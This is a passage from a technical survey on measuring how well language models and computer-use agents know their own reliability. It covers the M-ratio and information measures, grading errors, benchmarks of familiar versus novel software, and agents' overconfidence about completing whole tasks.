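$$\text{M-ratio} = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

Suppose two models both have an AUROC of 0.66 on the "Send" question, which is a meta-d′ of 1 in the table's simplified terms. If the first model's d′ is also 1, its M-ratio is 1, and its confidence reflects all the evidence behind its answers. If the second model's d′ is 2, its M-ratio is 0.5, and its confidence reflects only half the evidence behind its answers. Fleming and Lau call this ratio metacognitive *efficiency* and distinguish it from *sensitivity*, which AUROC measures.

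Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, applied the M-ratio to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. Across the nine model-task combinations, AUROC closely followed d′ (rank correlation 0.9). GPT-5's AUROC differed between tasks, while its M-ratio did not differ significantly. Mistral had a higher M-ratio on speech and writing than DeepSeek had on positive and negative sentences, but a lower AUROC.

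When the researchers compared different models on the same task, however, AUROC and the M-ratio mostly agreed. The M-ratio's correction mattered most when difficulty varied, as it does when an evaluator moves an agent from one application to another.

The M-ratio needs a lot of data. Servajean and Servajean used 10,000 to 20,000 trials for each estimate, and the ratio is unstable when d′, its denominator, is small. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) ran the same 3,000 questions through one small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, at two levels of numerical precision. The M-ratio for questions on the arts went from 0.61, the worst of four subjects, to 1.54, the best. The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.00 between the two sets of M-ratios, but the correlation calculated from its printed values is −0.2. Ranking the subjects by AUROC gave the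 same order both times, but at the higher precision the top three values were within 0.012 of each other, so the perfect match is partly luck.

That experiment also has a more basic fault, which is that the questions were open-ended.

### Why the ratio doesn't suit free clicks

Computing the M-ratio requires a decision between two alternatives and a d′ for that decision. A model that answers "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" makes no such decision, and there is no second kind of trial on which it could raise a false alarm. An evaluator can treat "right" and "wrong" as the two alternatives, but *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) explains that d′ and meta-d′ then both come from the same table of correctness against confidence, so their ratio stays near 1 regardless of the model's self-knowledge. Servajean and Servajean allow the relabelling but warn that it may break the theory's assumptions.

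The M-ratio could likewise be used with computer-use agents on interface questions that have two answers, such as whether a button is active or whether a task is complete (without the "Unknown" option). It doesn't fit a free click, because the agent chooses among millions of pixels. An evaluator could instead mark one control on the screen, choosing the correct one in half the trials, and ask the agent whether it is correct. This would give a proper d′, but only for checking a marked control, which is easier than finding the right one.

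### Information about correctness

For open-ended answers, Cacioli uses a measure from information theory that Peter Dayan introduced in *Metacognitive Information Theory*. It asks how much of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right disappears once someone knows the confidence score:

$$\frac{H(y) - H(y \mid c)}{H(y)}, \qquad H(y) = -a\log_2 a - (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

H(y) is the entropy of correctness at accuracy a. It is 1 bit when an answer is as likely to be right as wrong and 0 when correctness is certain. H(y | c) is the average entropy that remains within groups of answers with similar confidence. The measure is 0 if confidence carries no information about correctness, as when an agent gives its overall success rate as its confidence in every answer, and 1 if confidence fully determines whether each answer is correct.

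In the familiar application, eight of ten clicks are right, so H(y) is 0.722 bits. If the evaluator splits the clicks at a confidence of 0.80, the six clicks in the upper group are all right, which leaves no uncertainty. Two of the four in the lower group are right, which leaves 1 bit. The average is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, and (0.722 − 0.4)/0.722 is 0.446. The novel application gives 0.048 with the same split. If the evaluator moves the cut to 0.90, the order reverses:

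| Cut | Familiar | Familiar, shuffled | Novel | Novel, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.446 | 0.144 | 0.048 | 0.093 |
| 0.90 | 0.163 | 0.138 | 0.573 | 0.099 |

With the first cut, the agent seems to have self-knowledge in the familiar software but not in the novel one, and the second cut reverses this result. Both cuts are reasonable, and the agent's clicks and scores are the same under both.

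The shuffled columns give the average result after randomly reassigning the confidence scores to the clicks. This average should be 0, since shuffled scores carry no information about which clicks are correct, but small samples always contain some accidental patterns. Subtracting the average is the standard correction, and the reversal remains afterward (0.30 and −0.05 with the first cut, 0.03 and 0.47 with the second). Finer groups would strengthen these accidental patterns. If every click had its own group, no uncertainty would remain in any group, and both applications would get a perfect 1, shuffled or not. An evaluator therefore has to fix the groups before seeing the results, and needs far more than ten clicks.

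Dividing by the entropy also doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition* proves that, under its assumptions, a classifier that makes any errors can't reach a score of 1. This is easiest to see with two choices, because a model that knew its answer was wrong would give the other one. A clicking agent can know that its click is probably wrong without knowing a better one, so the limit needn't apply to it.

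### A finding that two corrections changed

Cacioli's study of this measure covers four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperature settings, for a total of 224,000 trials. Cacioli used the average log-probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence score and split the scores into eight groups.

The first version used the M-ratio, which Cacioli withdrew for the reason given above. The second used normalised information and found that, on the TriviaQA questions, ranking the models by how informative their confidence was gave exactly the reverse of their accuracy ranking. The third version, from July 2026, traces most of that pattern to the program that marked the answers. The program accepted only exact or nearly identical strings, so it often rejected correct answers contained in longer sentences. Compared with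 human marking, it missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's.

Better marking raised Mistral-7B's measured accuracy from 42.7% to 56.0% and cut its normalised information from 0.328 to 0.206, moving it from first to third on that measure. The rank correlation between normalised information and accuracy weakened from −1.00 to −0.80, and on a second set of questions it was 0.00. With only four models, a correlation of 0.80 or stronger, positive or negative, would occur by chance a third of the time. Normalised information still varied twofold between models, and for all four it was lowest on science and technology.

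Marking errors that have nothing to do with confidence do less damage. If a share p of the answers marked right are really right, and a share q of those marked wrong are really wrong, the measured AUROC is

$$0.5 + (p + q - 1)(\text{AUROC} - 0.5)$$

With 10% errors in both groups, a true value of 0.875 is measured as 0.80. The formula fails when the errors correlate with the score, and the measured value can then be too high or too low. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) treats this case separately. A coordinate parser that rejects one agent's format more often than another's could distort click results as the faulty marker distorted Mistral's. Of the answers the corrected marker still rejects, 18.4% are right, and this rate differs between models by a factor of 2.4.

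The correction strengthened one result. If each model answers only the half of the questions it is surest of, accuracy rises from 47.8% to 74.0% for Llama-3-8B-Base, from 58.4% to 82.8% for its instruction-trained version, and from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma-2-9B. Models with higher normalised information gained more. Gemma was the most accurate when the models answered every question, but the instruction-trained Llama overtook it when they answered only half.

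The perfect correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Four models would line up by chance one time in 24, and AUROC ranked them identically, so the new measure added nothing on this sample. The gain also depends on how much room a model has to improve. A perfect ranking would have gained 47.8 points for the base model and 41.6 for the instruction-trained one. As a share of the possible gain, the instruction-trained model gained more (59% against 55%), which reverses their order.

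### Other proposals from 2026

*Rescaling confidence* (2026) applies meta-d′ to the design of the confidence scale. According to Cacioli's summary, more than 78% of answers on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round numbers. Two agents with equal self-knowledge could therefore differ on any of these measures just because one has more distinct scores to use.

*Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) borrows the idea of validity scales from clinical questionnaires, where they show whether someone's answers are fit to interpret, and uses it to screen models' confidence reports. In *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether the screen predicts how well a model does at selective prediction, the practice of keeping only the answers it is surest of. Twenty models answered 524 items and, for each one, chose whether to keep or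 withdraw the answer and whether to bet on it. The 14 models that passed the screen had a mean AUROC of 0.624, and the three that failed had 0.357. This is a fairly easy test, since the screen and selective prediction both measure whether confidence goes with correctness, on the same items.

Normalised information can be high even when a model is more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, as one of the three failures shows. DeepSeek-R1 kept 18% of its answers, and only a quarter of those were right, while 98.6% of the answers it withdrew were right. Its AUROC was 0.031, and only 11% of its most confident tenth of answers were right, against 85% of all its answers. But knowing whether R1 kept or withdrew an answer still makes it much easier to predict whether the answer was right, so those choices alone give a normalised information of about 0.61, twice the best value among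 the four smaller models. An evaluator who reports normalised information should therefore report AUROC too.

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could solve each item in six benchmarks, then checked for every pair whether the more confident model did better. Relative confidence rarely predicted which model did better, and the effect disappeared after adjusting for overall accuracy. A model's self-assessment matched another model's results about as well as its own. On factual questions, the models mostly agreed on which items were hard and differed in how readily they said yes. The models gave only yes-or-no judgments about questions, not finished answers, so an agent that rates its confidence in a click it has already chosen may do better. The comparison would be easy to repeat for clicks by testing each agent's confidence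 against the other agents' errors.

### Remedies for tests on graphical interfaces

An evaluator can start by giving every agent the same screenshots and instructions, but the tests still won't be equal, because the agents will fail on different items. The evaluator can then make the labels identical by computing AUROC only on the items that both agents got right or both got wrong. But a shared sense of difficulty helps most on these items. Moran and Whiting found that the link between confidence and performance collapsed without the items on which all models agreed. The items on which two agents differ are better evidence of whether each agent knows its own abilities in particular, but there may be few of them.

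Experimenters who study people often adjust the task until everyone performs equally well, and then compare AUROCs. For clicks, an evaluator could equalize accuracy by discarding results. Suppose the evaluator keeps the four right clicks in the novel application and one of the six wrong ones, picked at random, so that accuracy is 0.8 as in the familiar application. The average AURC drops from 0.323 to 0.065, close to the familiar application's 0.058, so most of the gap came from the difference in accuracy. The average AUROC stays at 0.875, because random discarding doesn't change which kinds of errors the agent makes. To match the kinds of errors, the evaluator would have to change the task, for example by shrinking the screenshots for the stronger agent until it misses as often as the weaker one. The agents would then no longer see the same test, and blurry screenshots may cause errors that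 are unusually easy to notice.

Sorting items into bands of difficulty and comparing agents within each band avoids some of this. The difficulty has to come from somewhere, and human ratings are a poor source. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, estimated the difficulty of exam questions from the results of more than 20 models, using the Rasch model, in which the chance of success depends only on the gap between a test-taker's ability θ and an item's difficulty β:

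$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

Questions that were hard for students were often trivial for the models, and the models' own difficulty ratings predicted their errors barely better than chance. For clicks, it is therefore better to estimate difficulty, β, from a panel of other agents, so that the tested agents' own errors don't define the bands. Each band will contain few errors, so its AUROC will be imprecise. Banding also discards an agent's ability to recognise screens on which most agents fail, which is useful because it gives the agent a good reason to slow down, even if it knows nothing specific about itself.

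Whichever of these an evaluator chooses, they should report accuracy and the number of errors next to every AUROC, AURC and ECE. This takes no extra work. It doesn't correct the scores, but it lets readers see when two figures come from very different sets of errors, as they do for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on ScreenSpot-V2.

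## Comparing familiar and novel software

The running example assumes that one application is familiar to the model and the other is novel. With real software, the evaluator has to establish this, and developers rarely publish their models' training data. If the model did see the "novel" application in training, a good AUROC there is weak evidence about new software. If the application is new but also much harder to use, the agent may do worse in it for reasons unrelated to novelty.

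### Software released after the training cutoff

The simplest way to find novel software is to pick an application released after the model's training cutoff, the date when its developers stopped collecting data. This works with any model, including commercial ones, but it doesn't guarantee that the application is new to the model. Developers often continue training with newer material after the main stage, and an application may have had a public test version, a manual or video tutorials well before its release. New versions of old programs don't qualify, since most of their menus and icons are years old.

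The test also goes out of date. An application released in March is novel to a model with a January cutoff but perhaps not to that model's successor, so an evaluator can't use the same applications to compare several generations of models.

Before relying on a date, the evaluator can ask the model questions about the application without showing it the interface, such as which entries the File menu contains. Specific correct answers are strong evidence that the model has encountered the application. Wrong answers are much weaker evidence that it hasn't, because a model may recognise a screen that it can't describe from memory.

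### Applications held out of training

Researchers who train a model themselves can leave some applications out of its training. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Generalization in Online Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Agents*, using AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 types of task in 20 Android applications, with scripts that check the results. Each type is a template with blanks, such as the name and text of a new note, which a program can fill in to produce many concrete tasks. Their benchmark, AndroidWorld-Generalization, has three tests. For each one, they trained a model by letting it attempt tasks and reinforcing what led to success, and measured how much its success rate rose.

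| What is new in the test | Training tasks | Test tasks | Gain after 500 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the details, such as names and dates | 1,149 | 234 | 21.8 points |
| The type of task | 836 | 54 | 15.7 points |
| The application | 905, in 12 applications | 48, in 5 other applications | 8.3 points |

A different training algorithm gave gains of 17.1, 15.7 and 8.3 points. The paper's abstract reports 26.1 points for new details, but that figure comes from a longer, staged training run and a wider set of test tasks. The 21.8-point figure is therefore the fairer comparison.

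The figure for new applications is weak evidence, since 8.3 points on 48 tasks is a difference of four tasks. The tests also use different tasks. Their average difficulty ratings are nearly the same (1.68 to 1.72), but five applications can easily be unusual in ways that an average rating doesn't reflect.

A bigger problem is that the model may have encountered the five test applications before Gu and colleagues trained it. They started from UI-TARS-7B, whose developers had already trained it on many recorded sessions with graphical interfaces, so the applications are certain to be novel only relative to the last stage of training. To guarantee more, a researcher would have to control the training data from the start, which hardly anyone can afford.

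### Synthesised applications

Another option is to create the software, as *SoftwareGym* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does. AI agents write a specification for, say, a mail program, design several interfaces for it and write the code. Another model then operates the program with mouse and keyboard and reports what fails, and the coding agents repair it. The researchers made 182 desktop applications in twelve categories this way. In a sample of 20, each application cost about 71 dollars and took about four hours on average. The first versions passed 54.9% of their tests on average, and the third versions passed 91.5%.

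A model trained before these applications were created cannot have seen them. That advantage ends once a developer trains on them, and Jin and colleagues built the collection mainly for training. Some functions still fail, so an evaluator has to check every control before testing an agent. Otherwise, a correct click on a broken button could count as an error.

For evaluation, the researchers wrote ten tasks for one application from each category and checked them by hand. GPT-5.4 solved 74.2% of these 120 tasks, almost the same as its 73.8% on 244 tasks from OSWorld, which uses real applications. Other models did much worse on the new tasks. Qwen3.7-Plus and EvoCUA-32B both solved 67.6% of the OSWorld tasks, but only 38.3% and 35.0% of the new ones. These models may have learned OSWorld's applications in particular. The drop could also come from differences between the two sets of tasks, which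 are not matched. The new tasks include decoys and objects that the agent must leave alone, and these could trouble some models more than others in any software.

Both scores count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. An agent that succeeds in one attempt out of three therefore gets full credit, although a well-calibrated confidence would be about 0.33. An evaluator who records confidence needs the result of each attempt.

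A better comparison comes from training the same 9-billion-parameter model on different software and testing every version on both sets of tasks:

| Trained on sessions in | OSWorld tasks solved | SoftwareGym tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 41.4% | 25.8% |
| OSWorld's applications | 61.5% | 33.3% |
| Synthesised applications | 57.0% | 40.0% |

Each trained version did better than the other on the kind of software it had practised on, by 4.5 points on OSWorld and 6.7 points on SoftwareGym. Differences in difficulty between the benchmarks can't explain this, because the models attempted the same tasks within each benchmark. One training set being better overall can't explain it either, because the model trained on that set would have won on both benchmarks. The gaps are only 11 and 8 tasks, so their size is uncertain. Anyone who trains a model could copy this design and also record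 the model's confidence.

### New software with old conventions

Training on synthesised software raised the model's score in every OSWorld application, which could only happen if the new and old programs have a lot in common. The SoftwareGym agents begin each design from the functions of a mature product in the same category. Designs for one category came out nearly alike until the researchers required different layouts, which raised the average on a measure of structural difference from 4.9 to 83.6. All the programs also use the same toolkit for building interfaces, so their buttons and dialogs probably still look similar.

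A test of how an agent will cope with next year's mail programs should keep the usual interface conventions, because those programs will have them too. But a test of whether the agent notices that it is guessing needs unconventional controls, like the archive icon in the earlier example.

An evaluator can also report degrees of novelty. *CoAdapt-GUI* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent in 13 held-out Android applications. Six belonged to Google Play categories that appeared in training, and seven did not. Before any practice in the new applications, the agent completed 47.2% of the tasks in the first group and 29.4% in the second. Some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty between the applications, but "unseen" clearly covers a range of situations.

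An application also becomes less novel as an agent gains experience with it. On the five held-out applications of AndroidWorld-Generalization, success rose from 27.1% to 37.5% after brief further training on eight practice tasks per application. Guo and colleagues reached 45.0% by also letting the agent build up written guidance on using the applications. An evaluator should therefore clear the agent's memory between test items, or report how much experience the agent had with the application when it gave each confidence score.

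### The same goals in 52 applications

*Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) introduces AnyAppBench, the closest thing to a matched comparison. It takes 11 applications from AndroidWorld, in ten categories such as calendars, contacts and music players, and adds 41 others that do the same jobs. Each category has ten goals, such as setting an alarm for 6:00 PM, which gives 520 pairings of a goal with an application. Each goal has the same starting state and success condition in every application in its category, and a separate script for each application checks the result. People confirmed that they could finish every task with the six basic actions available to the agents.

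Eleven agents that worked from the instruction alone completed, on average, 38.7% of the tasks in the original applications and 27.3% in the added ones. Including two systems that combined a commercial model as planner with a separate model for grounding raises the averages to 43.6% and 31.4%. All 13 did worse in the added applications. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the eleven, completed 81.1% of the goals from AndroidWorld in the original applications and 52.1% in the added ones.

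A lack of planning doesn't seem to explain the drop. Five agents received a list of general steps for each goal, which Gemini wrote without seeing the application. The lists raised success by 3.2 points in five categories and lowered it by 3.5 points in the other five. They helped slightly more in the original applications, so they did not close the gap between the original and new ones.

A public benchmark may be misleading as the familiar half of a comparison, because an agent can know the benchmark's tasks better than the software. This was apparently true of UI Voyager-4B, which completed 53.9% of AndroidWorld's own goals in the original applications but only 23.2% of the new goals that Tran and colleagues wrote for the same applications. Most of the other agents showed no such drop, and the average over all 13 hardly changed (46.0% against 45.2%).

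Tran and colleagues don't claim to test strictly unseen software, because they don't know what most of the agents saw in training. The 41 added applications already existed, so a model may have seen some of them. The 11.4-point drop therefore measures the effect of moving to other applications, which are probably less familiar on average. The drop could be larger on strictly novel software.

AnyAppBench, SoftwareGym and AndroidWorld-Generalization report success rates as their main results, without confidence scores. They show that agents do worse in unfamiliar software, but not whether the agents' confidence falls too.

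### Consumer and professional software

Confidence scores exist for ScreenSpot-V2 and ScreenSpot-Pro, but the two datasets do not necessarily separate familiar software from novel software. Kumar and colleagues describe a move between such datasets as a shift to "out-of-distribution" data, meaning that someone chooses a confidence method on one kind of data and uses it on another. This can happen even when the software is not new to the model.

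Many of the professional programs in ScreenSpot-Pro, such as Photoshop, are decades old and widely covered in tutorials and screenshots on the web. A model may well have seen more of Photoshop than of some minor phone application in ScreenSpot-V2. GPT-5.4 more than doubled its accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro when it could enlarge the screenshot, which adds no information about the software, so much of the benchmark's difficulty is visual. MAI-UI-8B's confidence hardly fell on ScreenSpot-Pro, which shows that it failed to allow for small targets on large screens but may be weak evidence of how it would react to a program it had never seen.

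### Designing the comparison

A comparison that isolates novelty could go as follows:

1. Choose several categories of software and write goals for each, with conditions for success that don't depend on the application.
2. In every category, pick several familiar and several novel applications. Record the version of each one and the reason for calling it novel.
3. Ask people who have used none of these applications to attempt the goals. Keep a set of applications in which they succeed about equally often and take about equally long.
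4. Run the agent everywhere with the same prompt and the same confidence score. Set any threshold and fit any correction on the familiar applications, and then leave both unchanged.
5. Report the results for each application, and resample whole applications to calculate intervals.

The people in step 3 need to be new to all the applications, because someone who uses a program every day will find it easier than an equally simple one they have just opened. Such people may be hard to find for very popular programs, and the evaluator may have to give everyone some practice in the novel applications instead. A task that people can finish in both applications may still be harder in one of them. Setting an alarm, for example, might take four taps in one clock application and twelve in another. AnyAppBench sets one step limit per goal, whichever application is used, so the longer route leaves less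 room for mistakes.

Matching the applications on people's performance rather than the agent's accuracy preserves the drop in accuracy that the evaluator wants to measure.

Step 4 matters most for scores that require training. If an evaluator retrains a classifier on labelled clicks from the novel application, the test no longer shows how well the classifier works on a program without labels.

Step 5 is necessary because clicks in the same application tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose an evaluator tests A applications with n clicks in each, the average success rate is p, and the true success rate varies between applications with standard deviation s. The standard error of the average is then

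$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s^2}{A} + \frac{p(1-p) - s^2}{A\,n}}$$

If p = 0.5 and s = 0.25, the standard error is 18 points for 200 clicks in two applications and 6 points for 200 clicks spread over 20 applications. An evaluator who treated the clicks as independent would calculate 3.5 points in both cases. This value of s is within the range of 20 to 37 points that Tran and colleagues typically found between their added applications.

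AnyAppBench reports a drop of 11.4 points, with an interval of 9.1 to 14.1. The interval comes from resampling individual combinations of agent, application and goal, so it is probably too narrow to account for a different choice of applications. The same limitation applies to a test in which the original application beat the added ones on 39 of 50 goals. Those goals came from five categories, and if the original text-message application is unusually easy to use, that advantage will affect all ten of its goals.

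The running example has only one familiar and one novel application, so every resample of applications would contain the same two and the interval would have zero width. That interval would be meaningless, because twenty clicks in two programs can't show how the agent would do in a third.

### One threshold in two applications

The twenty clicks show what step 4 can reveal. A threshold of 0.80 fits the familiar application, where the agent made no errors at or above that score, but in the novel application three of the six clicks that scored at least 0.80 were wrong.

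The AUROC is again 0.875 within each application but only 0.81 when the clicks are pooled, because wrong clicks in novel software often score as high as correct clicks in familiar software.

Now suppose the agent had recognised that it was in unfamiliar software and lowered all its scores there by 0.40:

| | Familiar | Novel | Novel, scores lowered by 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
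| Success rate | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Clicks scored 0.80 or higher | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Errors among those clicks | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| AUROC within the application | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| AUROC pooled with the familiar clicks | | 0.81 | 0.87 |

The threshold now blocks every novel click, which prevents three errors but also stops three correct clicks. The clicks in the novel application keep the same order, so the AUROC there doesn't change. The Brier score there improves from 0.337 to 0.185 because the clicks' scores are now much closer to the real success rate.

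The lowered scores also make a shared threshold more useful. Suppose a user will accept at most one error in every six clicks. With the original scores, the agent can carry out at most 8 of the 20 clicks within that limit if both applications share a threshold. With the lowered scores, a threshold of 0.50 lets it carry out 13, of which two are wrong.

### Noticing new software and ranking clicks within it

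The agent in the running example can tell which clicks within an application are likely to be wrong, but it does not recognize when an application is unfamiliar and errors will be more common. A score that depended only on the application's name would distinguish familiar applications from unfamiliar ones, but not correct clicks from wrong ones within the same application.

Pooled AUROC mixes comparisons within an application with comparisons across applications. Of the 96 pairs of a correct and a wrong click, 40 come from the same application and 56 from different ones. The agent orders 35 of the same-application pairs correctly (87.5%) and, counting ties as half, 43 of the cross-application pairs (77%). Lowering the scores in the novel application raises the cross-application figure to 87%. It doesn't reach 100% because correct clicks in the novel application now rank below errors in the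 familiar one.

A pooled AUROC compares right clicks with wrong ones, and the share of these pairs that come from the same application falls as applications are added. If 50 applications each had the same number of right clicks and the same number of wrong clicks, only one pair in 50 would come from a single application, so the pooled AUROC would almost entirely reflect comparisons between applications. An AUROC on all of ScreenSpot-Pro pools 23 applications, so it could be high even if the score were poor at identifying wrong clicks within any one application.

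To measure the ability to rank, an evaluator should calculate AUROC within each application and average the results, giving more weight to applications with more pairs. The average has to exclude applications where every click was right or every click was wrong. To measure the ability to notice, the evaluator can compare the agent's average confidence in each application with its success rate there.

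A supervisor can make up for an agent that doesn't notice new software by labelling some of its clicks in each new application and setting a separate threshold there. No threshold helps if the agent can't rank its clicks, but its scores may still be good enough to decide whether it should work in an application at all.

A drop in confidence in new software isn't always a good sign. If people find two applications equally easy and the agent succeeds equally often in both, lower confidence in the new one only leads to needless questions. Ideally, an agent in a new program would stay confident about the standard "Save" button and become less confident about the icons it doesn't recognise, but a uniform drop of 0.40 lowers its confidence in both equally.

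### Which confidence methods carry over

Kumar and colleagues used their ARGUS benchmark to measure a different kind of transfer, whether the ranking of confidence methods carries over between models and datasets. They ranked the methods by AUROC for each combination of model and dataset, then calculated the rank correlation between pairs of these rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

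| What changes | Pairs compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset, with the same open model | 24 | 0.79 |
| The open model, with the same dataset | 24 | 0.69 |
| From an open to a commercial model, with the same dataset | 12 | 0.08 |

The average over all 120 pairs of open-model results is 0.705, so the 72 pairs in which both the model and the dataset change must average about 0.68. Changing both lowers the average hardly more than changing the model alone. For a given open model, the method that best finds errors in one dataset is probably among the better ones in another.

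The figure of 0.08 is harder to interpret because it covers only the eight methods that also work with commercial models and starts from a single open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B. With eight methods, unrelated rankings would often have correlations above 0.4 or below −0.4, and the 12 results range from −0.76 to 0.88. The correlations between open models are also probably raised by near-duplicates among their 27 methods and by the hidden-state classifiers, which usually rank highest. Repeating those comparisons with the same eight methods would be fairer. Still, the rankings for commercial models hardly agree even with each other (0.127 on average), so Kumar and colleagues are right to advise choosing a method again for each new commercial model.

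None of these correlations shows whether a threshold or a probability carries over. Kumar and colleagues state that they compare the choice of method, not the scores themselves, and they refit every trained method on labelled clicks from the dataset on which they test it. In the running example, AUROC could rank the methods identically in both applications even though a threshold of 0.80 works in only one. *SafeGround*'s guarantee has the same limitation because it assumes that new clicks come from the same source as the calibration clicks.

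It is still an open question how a classifier trained in one set of applications performs when used unchanged in another. Kumar and colleagues name this as a natural follow-up.

### Earlier work on shifted data

Researchers studied this question in other fields before computer-use agents were common. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) tested classifiers on data that drifted away from their training data, such as increasingly blurred or noisy photographs. Calibration got worse as the drift increased, whichever method they used. Good calibration on ordinary test data did not reliably predict good calibration on the altered data, and a correction fitted to ordinary data became much less effective. Averaging several separately trained networks worked best on the altered data.

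*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) studied when a model should decline to answer. Kamath, Jia and Liang trained a question-answering model on one collection of questions and tested it on a mix of questions from that collection and other sources, with a single confidence threshold for all of them. The model's probabilities were too high on the unfamiliar questions. At a required accuracy of 80%, it could answer 48% of the questions.

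They then trained a small second model to predict errors, using questions from the original collection and a single unfamiliar source. When they tested it on other unfamiliar sources, the share of questions answered at the same accuracy rose to 56%. The improvement is modest, but it required no labels from the test sources.

The same approach would suit computer-use agents. An evaluator with 20 novel applications could label clicks in ten of them, fit a correction to these and the familiar clicks, and test it on the other ten. If the error rate at the chosen threshold stayed near its target there, the correction would have captured something general about unfamiliar software. An evaluator who drew both calibration and test clicks from all 20 applications couldn't tell whether the correction generalized or only fit those 20.

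## From single actions to whole tasks

Nearly all the measurements so far concern single clicks, but a user who asks an agent to rebook a flight cares whether the flight gets rebooked. Even perfectly calibrated confidence in every click would not give the probability that the agent completes the task.

### Why calibrated steps don't give a calibrated task

Multiplying an agent's confidence in each step can misstate its chance of completing the whole task, even when each confidence is perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues show this with a two-step task that succeeds only if both steps do. A fair coin decides the outcome, so both steps succeed on heads and both fail on tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for each. The product is 0.25, but the task succeeds half the time.

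Now suppose the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails. A confidence of 0.5 is still right for each step and the product is still 0.25, but the task never succeeds.

Steps depend on a common "coin" whenever they rely on the same piece of knowledge. An agent that doesn't know whether a program puts the day or the month first will probably enter the arrival and departure dates both correctly or both wrongly. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the chance that both succeed is:

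$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2, \qquad \text{where } s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

Here s is the standard deviation of a step's outcome. With both rates at 0.5, the formula gives 0.5 when ρ is 1 and 0 when ρ is −1. The confidence scores for single steps contain no information about ρ.

Lin and colleagues compared the product of per-step success rates with the share of error-free runs in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores through text commands. They counted a step as correct if it didn't lengthen an expert program's plan for the rest of the task. For Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave 49%, but the agent completed 20 steps without an error in 62% of runs. Over 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%. The product was too low because errors tended to occur in the same runs.

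Overconfidence has the opposite effect, and it compounds. When a model answered chains of four unrelated questions, the ECE of its confidence was 0.16 to 0.20 for single questions and 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains, with chain confidence calculated as the product of the single-question confidences. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence moved the product by 0.47 and the correlation moved it by only 0.05. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the product is too high or too low.

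The product also falls with every added step. In the running example, the ten confidence scores multiply to 0.08 in both applications. An agent that is 98% sure of every step would have a product of 36% after 50 steps. Since long runs fail more often, the product may predict failure only because it reflects the number of steps. To test this, *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) replaced the real confidences with random numbers, one per step, and multiplied those. The influence of length differed between benchmarks and was small on one.

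### Mistakes that an agent can undo

Multiplying the steps' success probabilities also assumes that one wrong step ruins the task, but agents can press Undo, reopen a menu or try again. If each of ten steps has an independent 10% chance of going wrong, the chance of making no errors is 35%. If the agent repairs half its errors, the chance of ending with no unrepaired errors is 60%.

In ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B made at least one wrong step in 201 of 512 runs, and about 20 of those runs still succeeded. The published totals also imply that about 68 of the 311 runs without a wrong step failed. A step that makes no progress still counts as correct, so an agent can use up its 50 steps and fail without ever making a wrong one. Assuming that a run succeeds only when it has no wrong steps would therefore have given the wrong result for about 17% of runs.

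The agent often repaired its first error but rarely went on to complete the task. After 60% of first errors, the remaining plan later returned to its earlier length, yet only 10% of runs with an error succeeded. On average, the first error came about a third of the way through the run, and the agent's confidence in that action was 0.86. Lin and colleagues conclude that the agent used up its steps undoing the damage. That is plausible, although difficult games could also cause both the errors and the failures.

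An evaluator could instead call a step right if the task can still succeed after it. A single wrong step would then mean the task fails, but nobody can see whether a step is right while the agent works. To estimate this, an evaluator would have to repeatedly restore the state after the step, let the agent continue, and count the successes.

### Asking before, during and after a task

It is simpler to ask the agent how likely the whole task is to succeed. Asking before the task can help a user decide whether to delegate it. Asking during the task can lead the agent to stop before it does more damage, and asking afterwards can help the user decide whether to check the work.

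*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared all three on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where an agent changes real software and automated tests check the result. A second agent, running on the same model, estimated the probability of success. It could read the files but not run or change them. Before the task, it saw only the description and the existing code, and afterwards it also saw the finished change. In a further variant, it was prompted to search for bugs before giving its estimate.

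| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean estimate before the task | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Mean estimate afterwards | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Mean estimate after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
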